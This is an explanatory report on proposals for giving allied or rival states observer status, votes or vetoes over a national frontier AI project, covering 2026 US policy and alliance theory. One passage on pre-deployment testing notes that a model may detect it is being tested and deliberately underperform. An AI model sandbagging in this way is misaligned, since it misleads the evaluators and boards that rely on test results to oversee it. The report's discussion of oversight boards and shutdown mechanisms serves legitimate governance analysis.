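# Foreign Observers and Governance Seats on a National Frontier AI Project

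## What would it mean to give other states a seat on a national AI project?

A national frontier AI project is a state's attempt to build the most capable AI, whether the state runs the work itself, commissions it or directly supervises it. The aim is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. The project runs on the host state's territory and under its law. If the host gets far ahead, other governments will want to know what it is building and how it plans to use the result. One proposal is to let them send observers to the project or hold seats in its governance. The foreign government might be a partner state, friendly to the host, or a rival state, which in most current proposals means China.

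One early decision would be whether to let a newly trained model do AI research, writing code and running experiments for its own successor. Nobody outside the project would use the model. The engineers' plan would go to a nine-member board that includes one representative of an allied state, along with a document arguing that the model is safe to use in this way. Whether that document reassures the representative's government depends on whether she received the test results or only a summary, whether she may question the people who ran the tests, whether her vote against the plan would change anything if the other eight members voted for it, and whether she may tell her government what she read or had to sign a secrecy agreement before joining the board.

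### Vote, observer status and veto

A governance seat is a voting place on the body that makes decisions for the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such a body in some detail, for an imagined AGI project under direct US government control. The board is civilian-led and consists of technical experts. An act of Congress would empower it to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. It could order technical teams to report to it, and its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. The proposed board is domestic, perhaps with members whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, but its design is a useful guide to the rights that might come with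 a foreign seat. An ally's representative would learn most of what she knows about the project through the rights to reports and access, since a vote by itself would give her no information.

The power of the ally's vote depends on the voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible matters, such as a new testing technique, and a supermajority (more than half, such as two thirds) for more serious ones, including internal deployment. On a board of nine with a two-thirds rule, six votes pass the plan, so the ally can block it only if three other members also vote no.

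The board in this design also judges only technical safety and, as far as possible, stays out of how the government uses AI for strategic purposes. This limit matters more for foreigners than for domestic experts, because an ally may worry less about an accident than about the host using the model against the ally's own networks or industries. A seat on this board would give the ally no vote on that question. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no sharp line between safety and strategy.

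Observer status is a right to attend meetings, receive documents or be present on site, without a vote. An agreement can grant any one of these rights without the others. An observer stationed at the data centre may see things that nobody raises in meetings.

An observer without a vote can still have influence. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US agency of up to five members, oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the department must let the board into those facilities and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them. The board therefore has a lot of information but very little authority. The four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, the 1945 body that counselled the President on nuclear energy, had a weaker role. They were not full members, and their recommendations were not binding.

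A veto is the right to block a decision alone. It can be written into a rule or built into equipment. A corporate example of a veto set by rule is the golden share, which lets its holder block certain decisions however little else of the company it owns. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, mentions advocates who want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies for cases where public safety is at risk. A treaty could give a foreign state the same kind of right over a national AI project.

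A foreign government with a formal right to halt a training run would still need someone to carry out the order. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the President halt a run alone, but also says that the data centre should, for security, have no connection to outside networks. That rules out a remote off switch, so the order has to go through a designated person inside the project. A foreign government would depend on the same person, who works for the host. Building the veto into the equipment would avoid this, for instance if the chips stopped working unless the foreign government kept renewing an authorisation. Controls built into chips are among the technologies Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to develop, so they may not be ready yet.

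Vetoes also differ in how long they last. In her design, any member of the technical staff can stop a training run immediately, but extending the stop requires approval from increasingly senior people, and the board makes the final decision. A foreign state could similarly have the right to stop a run for an hour or a month, without the power to block it permanently.

### Three arrangements that resemble a foreign seat

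When a host state gives other states seats on its national project, it still owns the computers and the model and employs the staff, so it could continue the project if the other states left. In a jointly owned international project, member states have seats on the board because they are owners. If one leaves, the members have to divide the property, and no single member can exclude the others on its own.

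Outside inspection of a treaty limit is narrower. States agree on a ceiling, such as the most computing power anyone may use in one training run, and inspectors check that nobody exceeds it. The inspectors need not learn what a model can do, and they have no say over anything below the ceiling. Such inspection is often compared to that under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which relies partly on inspectors who measure uranium enrichment on site. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the development of checking methods for AI outside the core project, because the methods are less sensitive than the models and other countries could more easily help with them there.

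A right to use the finished models makes a foreign state a privileged customer. It learns how those models behave when its own people use them, but nothing about any stronger model the host keeps for itself.

These categories overlap in real proposals. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), for example, is for an international project, but it leaves day-to-day control with the United States and gives other countries influence over only a few decisions. An inspector who lives at the data centre and receives the test reports is close to being an observer. If the rules say a meeting can't start without an observer, that observer has something like a veto, at least until someone amends the rules. What an arrangement lets its holder see and stop is therefore a safer guide than its label.

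### How a model comes about, and where a board could decide

A frontier model begins as a plan for a training run, which sets how many specialised chips will run, in which data centres, and for how many weeks or months. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to notify the government if they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 of these operations. A board could make its first decision once the plan is final and before training starts. Refusing a run at this stage wastes the least money, and no model yet exists for anyone to misuse.

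Pre-training comes next and is the longest stretch of computing in the traditional recipe. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the training program adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so theft is a serious worry, and the board's position changes once the weights exist. A refusal by the board after pre-training leaves the weights on the host's disks, so it works only if the host obeys it or something physical prevents their use.

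Hastings-Woodhouse puts a second checkpoint before post-training, the stage in which engineers tune the model for particular tasks, make it more efficient and add safety features. The project tests the model during and after both pre-training and post-training, giving it tasks to find out, for instance, whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The tests are an imperfect guide, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

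Her third checkpoint comes before internal deployment, which means using a model inside the project before releasing it or without ever releasing it. This is the decision the ally's representative faces. The board could allow the model to do safety research but forbid it to design its successor. It would vote again whenever the engineers wanted to give the model more computing power, new data or access to another system. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a given setting. A supermajority would have to accept it.

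Her list of checkpoints leaves out the last stage, release to outside users. The omission makes some sense for a government project, which might never release its best model. It also fits her reasons for wanting a board. While a model is still only in internal use, thieves can steal its weights, its developers can misuse it, and it can speed up AI research beyond what people can follow. A foreign seat with power over release alone would therefore come too late for the events that most concern other states.

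Checkpoints leave gaps, because a project may have many smaller training runs going at once, for debugging and experiments, and Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board concentrate on the largest model. To cover the time between votes, she adds reports to the board: on a regular schedule such as every quarter, whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. By her account, OpenAI's framework in 2025 set that factor at two for testing, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. The choice of factor is not purely technical, since at six a model could change a good deal between two reports without the board knowing.

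She also admits that nobody could yet produce a full safety case for models much stronger than those of 2025, a problem that no allocation of seats can fix. She concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A foreign member would then be voting on whether to wait, with incomplete evidence, while the host's officials worried about being overtaken.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The United States had no such board because it had no national AI project. Private companies build its frontier AI. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for the government to review certain frontier models before release. Because the review is tied to release, companies still make the earlier decisions, including whether to deploy a model internally.

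On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence). Business Standard describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord does not specify a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

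The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line from it saying that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The board committee is the closest thing in American practice to a body an ally might want to join, and a seat on it would be a good position from which to read audit reports. But in Business Standard's description, none of the four layers requires a training run or an internal deployment to wait for the committee's vote.

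The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, is a task force that coordinates federal policy, and is less of a national project than its name suggests. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Hindustan Times lists the Vice President and the Defense Secretary among its members. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the end of its 120 days in mid-February 2027. At that meeting it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One vice chair is to build a system through which companies warn the government early of breaches and hacks, and the charter reportedly raises the question of whether to make such warnings a legal duty. If they became one, the government would learn considerably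 more about what happens inside the companies but would not control it.

Nothing official in these months pointed to a government takeover. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that when the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, the attorney general said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". The idea of a takeover has supporters. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports a takeover for a different reason, distrust of the companies' owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control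 and government ownership.

Outright nationalisation may not be necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President allocate scarce materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far these powers extend in practice.

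Foreign governments have no place in the accord's four layers. The Justice Department's plans mention them as a danger. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum on "misuse of SI by foreign state and state-sponsored actors". The administration had agreed with China in September on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, with more talks due in November. But MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* reports that Trump ruled out any joint venture, saying it would give away secrets.

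## Who has proposed foreign seats, and in what form?

The proposals for giving other states a say in frontier AI come mostly from academics and think tanks, plus one from an AI company. The most detailed includes equity shares, voting thresholds and a draft treaty, while the idea of a US-led body with China as a member rests largely on remarks to reporters. The proposals also differ on whether a foreign state would join a jointly owned project, a private company or a body that sets standards for several companies. A jointly owned project can be very close to a national one if a single state holds most of the votes.

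### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes a new treaty organisation, "Intelsat for AGI", that would develop AGI on behalf of its members. It is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

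The organisation would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them, which gives them some hard power over AI development. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more willing to join, although TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, is Taiwanese. He also leaves out China because he presumes the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder, but he wants it to join later.

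Any other country, or an economic area such as the European Union, could become a non-founding member by buying equity and agreeing to the rules. Companies could also buy equity, which would give them a share of the profits but no votes.

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. He would reserve 10% for all countries "in good standing", including non-members, and sell the remaining 23% to non-founders in stages to pay for successive training runs. The eight partners would hold a little under 2% each on average, and a country would need more than 1% of the investment to have a representative on the board of governors. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand, one of the eight, would probably fall short.

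Governors would vote in proportion to equity. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. MacAskill gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. His main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Small founders would have good reason to insist on the first version, since a count of founders is one of the few places where New Zealand would have as much say as Germany.

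The main proposal gives three examples of major decisions: the AI's alignment targets, deployment, and the release of model weights. The list in the draft treaty is longer:

- which lab receives the contract to develop AGI;
- constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave (one such constraint would forbid loyalty to any single country or person);
- when to deploy a model;
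- whether to pass intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to private companies;
- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to exclude a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty;
- enforcement of the organisation's agreements.

MacAskill's draft also requires two thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules linking a model's abilities to the safety measures it needs.

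The decision to start a large training run is not on the list. The list also leaves unclear whether "deploy" covers using a model inside the project, for instance to do research on its successor. If it only means release to customers, the United States could start automating AI research by simple majority, unless the scaling policy prevented it. Partners would probably want a say in that decision more than in almost any other. They could get one by adding a line to the treaty, but they would have to do so before signing, while they still had leverage.

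Partners that joined would give up some freedom to train their own models. Under MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is less strict. A member could train its own model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, if the organisation approved and could verify that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research. Approval of these runs isn't listed among the major decisions either, so the United States could refuse permission to Britain or Japan with its own votes alone.

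MacAskill says much less about what the governors would see. Neither the proposal nor the draft treaty gives them a right to read test results, question engineers or station staff at a data centre. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse would give the members of her domestic board the same access as on-site contractors. The omission is awkward because MacAskill also wants very strong information security and would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Governors would depend on those companies for much of their information. Half of the computing power would be on the territory of founders other than the United States. A partner with a data centre at home would presumably know how much electricity it used, but electricity use is a poor guide to what a model can do.

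The United States would make most ordinary decisions and keep half of the computing power and about half of the returns on equity. To guard against an American takeover of the project, MacAskill would give each founding member's leader access to switches that shut down the data centres, and would split the encrypted weights between the founding members if technically feasible.

China would have two ways to benefit. It could buy equity, and with more than 1% of the investment it would have a governor and a vote. Or it could stay outside and remain in good standing by not training models above the threshold without permission and not attacking members. In return it would receive some equity, cheap but restricted access to the organisation's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade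 with countries that failed to qualify. Both routes would require China to give up independent frontier development in favour of a body in which its main competitor has over half the equity. The second would also give it no vote.

MacAskill expects the process to begin with advocacy inside the United States. Meanwhile, a small group of other democracies would agree on terms among themselves and negotiate with Washington as a bloc to gain bargaining power. Other countries would be invited afterwards. The first treaty would be temporary, with a definitive arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who would choose the experts, although the choice could affect how long the American majority lasted.

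He describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and it comes from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue. He thinks many of the specifics are wrong but that concrete proposals are easier to criticise. He calls the small founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control. He also has doubts about the general idea, because he worries that an international project could make worse decisions than well-regulated private development, be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power.

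### An allied partnership

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also proposes a joint project under American leadership, but as the last of four institutions. Governments would first regulate frontier training at home. An international AI agency, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then harmonise and monitor their rules. A chip agreement would deny advanced chips to states whose rules the agency had not certified. Finally, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would carry out frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls.

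The places in this partnership would go to American allies and companies. The partners would first agree on a pilot project, and its results would inform how much more they invested. Later they would add the remaining frontier projects. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the fifth and last phase. A rival might get chips earlier if it accepted the agency's safeguards, but without becoming a partner in the project.

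Under this scheme, governments inside and outside the partnership would get much of their information from the agency and from domestic regulators. The agency would first test frontier models, then monitor compliance with safeguards, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. Some of the checks would be designed to reveal very little. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly selected chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so this method could help reassure an ally that there was no secret project without revealing anything about the abilities of the official one.

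The host would benefit mainly from leading the project. Access to chips would be a key reason for other states to join, so the scheme would appeal most to countries that need American permission to buy them. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

He concedes that the four institutions may take years or decades to build. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres less important. Some of the domestic rules he hoped to build on, including Biden's 2023 order, are no longer in force.

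Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made a related proposal for a US project with a close coalition of allies. It is now mainly of interest as a precursor to later, more specific plans.

### Shares in place of seats

Foreign governments could also gain influence by buying part of the company that builds AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) recommends this as an alternative both to a national "Manhattan project" and to treaty organisations like the one MacAskill has in mind. One or more corporations would continue to develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could invest in them. Bostrom says this was already roughly the situation in 2025, when anyone with access to the stock market could buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta, although other investors held the controlling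 stakes.

In his main example, a single American firm called AGI Corp leads the field. Foreign governments may buy its shares, and he explicitly includes states that might otherwise count as strategic rivals. He suggests a possible cap of about 20% for any one country. A stake of that size would be much larger than the average partner's in Intelsat for AGI.

A large stake need not bring many votes, however. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each as illustrative numbers. If 1% of the company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a state that bought 20% of all the shares, all of them ordinary, would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely distributed. But he also says that the shares with more votes could go only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and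 that the United States might offer the right to buy those with the most votes in return for, say, support for restrictions on chip exports.

Bostrom doesn't say whether a foreign government could hold a seat on the board. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so a state with enough votes might be able to elect its own candidate, and nothing in the basic model rules this out. The host government could still prevent it. Bostrom points to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign attempts to acquire a controlling interest and sometimes a significant minority stake. Conditions on a purchase can also limit a foreign investor's voting rights and access to information. He recognises that investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, may need special waivers to take part. A director would normally owe her duties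 to the company, so she could not freely share what she learned with the government that backed her.

Without a director, a foreign state would see roughly what other shareholders see. It could learn something about revenue and risks from company accounts and announcements, but these are unlikely to include the results of a dangerous-capability test or a plan to automate research. Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the reasons AI companies have stayed private, since disclosure may help competitors, and he mentions listing in places such as the Cayman Islands as a way to reduce the requirements. That would make it easier for the company to go public, but its foreign shareholders could learn even less.

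The host government would keep its power to regulate. It could forbid AGI Corp to deploy a product, stop work on more advanced models until the company met certain safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto, in which the corporation and the government both hold significant power. If development became very fast, he would involve the government more closely, perhaps by embedding its representatives in the company or creating an oversight board. Those representatives or board members would see most of what an observer wants to see, and in his American example they would come from the US government.

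In exchange, the host would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom wants legal and practical backing for these promises, including data centres abroad that other governments could seize as a last resort, and perhaps a remote shutdown mechanism that needs several countries to act together. Other governments would also have some influence without owning any of the company, because they could refuse it access to their markets, use diplomacy, or, if it were a public benefit corporation (a company with a legally defined public mission), sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission.

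Bostrom claims only that the model compares well with realistic alternatives. Rival states might build their own AGI even after investing heavily in an American company, because dividends would not protect them if the United States restricted exports of the best systems. He writes that a share in the profits and some shareholder votes are at present "certainly not enough" to make US rivals abandon their own efforts, though they might marginally reduce the urgency or scale.

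He also grants that some governments might prefer an Intelsat-style organisation, partly because it would seem more legitimate and partly because their profits might escape American taxes. He replies that a treaty would take longer to negotiate, that private money would reduce the need for state funding, and that wealthy investors would have their own reasons to resist a government seizure. MacAskill's later version combines elements of both positions by letting companies buy equity but reserving the votes for states.

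### OpenAI's international body

OpenAI has proposed a global governance body rather than a seat on a national project. On 13 May 2026, just before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support such a body, led by the United States and with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane said it could resemble the IAEA. One way to set it up would be to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

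OpenAI's later texts are more guarded about membership. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint from 2 June 2026, recommends that "democratic nations" develop compatible safety frameworks, share information and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. It also suggests that the network of safety institutes could check whether governments are applying agreed safeguards. OpenAI also calls for stronger export controls to protect America's lead in computing power. This is compatible with inviting China into a standards body, since a government may want to negotiate from a position of strength, but it would make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept.

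A week later, the company's chief executive and chief scientist wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They said one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, including slowing frontier development when necessary. They did not mention China or discuss who would lead the organisation or how it would vote.

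Altman was more specific about leadership in a Financial Times article on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his call for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Government representatives would sit alongside independent technical experts. Altman wrote that the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs", which suggests a role beyond discussion, though the quoted passages do not describe any power to stop a training run.

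By September, Lehane (2026) was emphasising standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he promised that OpenAI would advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop. He proposed no new organisation and did not mention China. The evidence that OpenAI wants China inside a US-led body is therefore mainly what he told reporters in May.

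If the body grew out of a network of safety institutes, its members' powers might resemble those that OpenAI wants for CAISI. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend safety measures, not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. A foreign member of a body with similar powers would get some information about the models but could not veto their release.

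Under OpenAI's proposal, an ally could still learn of important developments before any release. OpenAI wants certified outside assessors to examine frontier developers periodically, including the powerful models they use internally and their progress towards AI that improves itself. The findings would go to CAISI, which would discuss their implications with international partners. Washington would decide how much detail an ally received, and Lehane's wish for safety tests in a classified setting would make the most sensitive results especially hard to share with China.

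Washington would also control access to the technology. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to pull two of its models. Altman's forum could promise access to countries that follow the rules, but it could not provide that access if the US government objected.

OpenAI acknowledges that new institutions are difficult to build and wants CAISI to take on responsibilities gradually. Enforcement is a bigger problem for the forum, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant. SiliconANGLE also cites analysts at the Brookings Institution, who urged the G7 governments to accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. White House officials had also indicated before the May summit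 that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

### What rivals and allies would get

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement to halt its development. The United States and China would each have a veto over the body in charge, which would give a rival far more authority than any of the plans above would. Sharing power over a halt may be easier than sharing power over a project, because the parties would have no new frontier model whose secrets they need to protect from each other.

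At the other extreme, Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralised US project gives neither allies nor rivals a seat on its domestic safety board. A foreign government would benefit only if the board made the project safer, and would have to trust the board's claim that it had done so.

Among the four proposals for foreign participation, Belfield's partnership serves only allies until its last phase. MacAskill and Bostrom both offer rivals something from the start, but MacAskill's plan requires them to give up independent frontier training, while Bostrom's asks only for money. The body Lehane described in May would include China as a member, but OpenAI's June blueprint is about cooperation between democracies. None of the four would give a rival a veto, except perhaps through a share in the collective shutdown mechanism that Bostrom mentions as an option.

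| Proposal | Who gets a place | What they could decide | What they would see | What the United States keeps | What a rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Eight partner founders; later, other countries that invest | Major decisions, jointly with the US | No stated right to test results or site access | 52% of equity, most ordinary decisions, half the computing power | A minority stake and vote, or benefits without a vote, if it gives up independent frontier training |
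| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Allied states and companies | A share in a joint project | Evaluations and audits through a separate international agency | Leadership of the project | Possible access to chips; agreements with the project only in the last phase |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Any investor, including foreign governments | Shareholder votes; board seats not specified | What the company discloses to shareholders | Power to block development or deployment, and to restrict foreign investors | Shares, possibly up to 20%, with fewer votes if the host prefers |
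| International body (OpenAI) | Governments and technical experts; China in Lehane's remarks | Common standards | Analysis of capabilities and risks, as far as the US shares it | Leadership, export controls, control over access to models | Possible membership, without a stated veto |

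## Why would a leading state let others in, and what would it risk?

A state that is far ahead in AI has a reason to keep other governments out, since any government with a vote might use it against the host. But powerful states have accepted limits on themselves before. Political scientists have a theory of why, which they developed mostly to explain the alliances and institutions the United States set up after 1945.

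### The case for self-restraint

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studies what the winners of major wars did with their sudden advantage. A winner can dominate the weaker states, abandon them and go home, or try to build an order that they will support willingly. The third course requires what he calls strategic restraint, in which the leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

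1. A major war leaves one state much stronger than the rest, and the weaker states fear that it will either dominate or abandon them.
2. While they are afraid, they have reason to arm, form alliances against the leader or keep their distance, and the leader needs more threats and rewards to get its way.
3. The leader can calm these fears by joining institutions that restrict its own freedom as well as theirs.
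4. The restrictions are believable if institutions become harder to abandon over time, and if the leader is a democracy, whose decisions other states can watch and influence.
5. The leader therefore gives up some immediate gains in exchange for an order that favours it and lasts longer.

Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the winner of an election can't do whatever it likes to the losers, so the losers can accept defeat. Institutions of this kind "limit the returns to power". In his account, the United States tried to bind other countries while leaving itself as free as possible, but NATO and the other post-war institutions still put some limits on it.

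He also expects a larger gap in power to make such a bargain easier, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. That should make seats more likely on an AI project whose host is far ahead. But a victor's lead will probably shrink as other countries rebuild, so it makes sense to trade some of it for a lasting arrangement. A state that is close to AGI may expect its lead to grow, and would then have less reason to make that trade.

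*The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999) explains why allies found American restraint believable. Power in the United States is spread over many offices that work largely in the open, so allies can see decisions coming and lobby at many points. Deudney and Ikenberry call this "penetrated" hegemony. Japanese companies, for example, influenced American trade policy by lobbying in Washington, although Americans had no comparable access in Tokyo.

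A secret AI project would close most of these channels. An ally can't lobby against an internal deployment it hasn't heard of. A governance seat could restore some of the access that secrecy takes away, which is probably the theory's best argument for one.

Weaker states have their own reason to want a place. Grieco (1995), in *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme*, argues that Germany's neighbours wanted a common currency because it would give them "voice opportunities", meaning chances to influence a stronger partner from inside a shared institution. The German central bank had dominated monetary policy under the earlier system. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, accepts that weaker states want this influence but finds Germany's agreement much harder to explain.

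By her account, Grieco offers two explanations for why Germany accepted monetary union. German officials may have believed that they could still protect their main objectives, such as stable prices, or they may have accepted some loss of influence to build a stronger European coalition against Japan. In the first case, monetary union hardly constrained them, while in the second, they accepted the constraint mainly because of competition with Japan. A state hosting an AI project might similarly grant seats because it expected to win the important votes anyway or because it needed partners against China.

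Some leading states have accepted much less voting power than their size and wealth would suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's examples include the nineteenth-century German customs union, in which Prussia had half the population and most of the wealth but only a quarter of the votes in the legislature.

### Do institutions bind the strong?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think institutions bind strong states only while those states find them useful. Robert Gilpin, as Ikenberry summarises him, argues that the rules of an international order reflect the power of its members, and that when power shifts far enough, the rules eventually change to match. If they are right, a seat that the host granted when it needed its partners would be worth little once the host could manage without them.

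The end of the Cold War was a partial test. Many realists expected NATO to weaken without a Soviet threat to hold it together. It did not, and Ikenberry argues in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that realists had underestimated how far international institutions bind their members. NATO's joint planning and shared military commands made it more than a promise to help in a war. The United States also kept the alliance even though American power had grown relative to everyone else's.

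The United States kept NATO after the Soviet Union collapsed, but that is only modest evidence about AI. Keeping NATO didn't require the United States to let allies decide how it used its most valuable technology. The Soviet collapse also didn't make allies useless to Washington, as AGI might.

There is better evidence that allies can influence particular decisions. Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation among Democracies* finds that European governments affected American policy in the Korean War, the test-ban negotiations of 1958–1963 and the Cuban missile crisis, although the United States was then by far the strongest member of the alliance. They relied on a norm of timely consultation, used pressure from their own publics as a bargaining tool, and formed coalitions with people inside the American government and society. Bures's *Cooperation within NATO* (1997), a study of British and French influence,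 proposes that such coalitions mattered more than the solidarity of the weaker allies.

None of this depended on a formal vote over American decisions, which is encouraging for observers. But either side can fail to consult the other. Risse-Kappen treats the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling Washington, as a violation of the alliance's norms. His chapter on Cuba takes its title from the fear that a strike there "may lose Berlin". That risk gave the Americans a reason to listen to Europeans. An ally of a country hosting an AI project would want to know whether the host would still have such a reason after AGI.

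### What partners and rivals bring to the bargain

Partners' strongest asset is the supply chain for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes many of the chips. In Forethought's Intelsat plan, MacAskill suggests that countries in this chain could promise the United States priority, expand production, or sell the most advanced chips only to the joint project. They could also threaten to cut off supplies or sell to China instead.

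Partners could also encourage their citizens who research AI to join the project, or forbid them to work on AI in the United States. They could contribute money, which would matter more if the largest training run cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as MacAskill's extrapolation implies. They could open their markets to the project's products or close them. And their participation could make the project look more legitimate to other countries and to American researchers who would hesitate to work for a purely national one.

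Many of these threats would hurt the country that made them. A Dutch ban on sales to American customers would cost ASML a great deal of business and be hard to maintain for long. MacAskill replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions and so requires it to give up little. That seems right for a seat with modest powers. A partner that wanted a veto over internal deployment would be asking for much more and would need a more credible threat.

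Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how excluded states might respond if progress became so rapid that the first project could dominate everyone else. They might steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb data centres. A well-armed state might also threaten war unless it received a copy of the weights.

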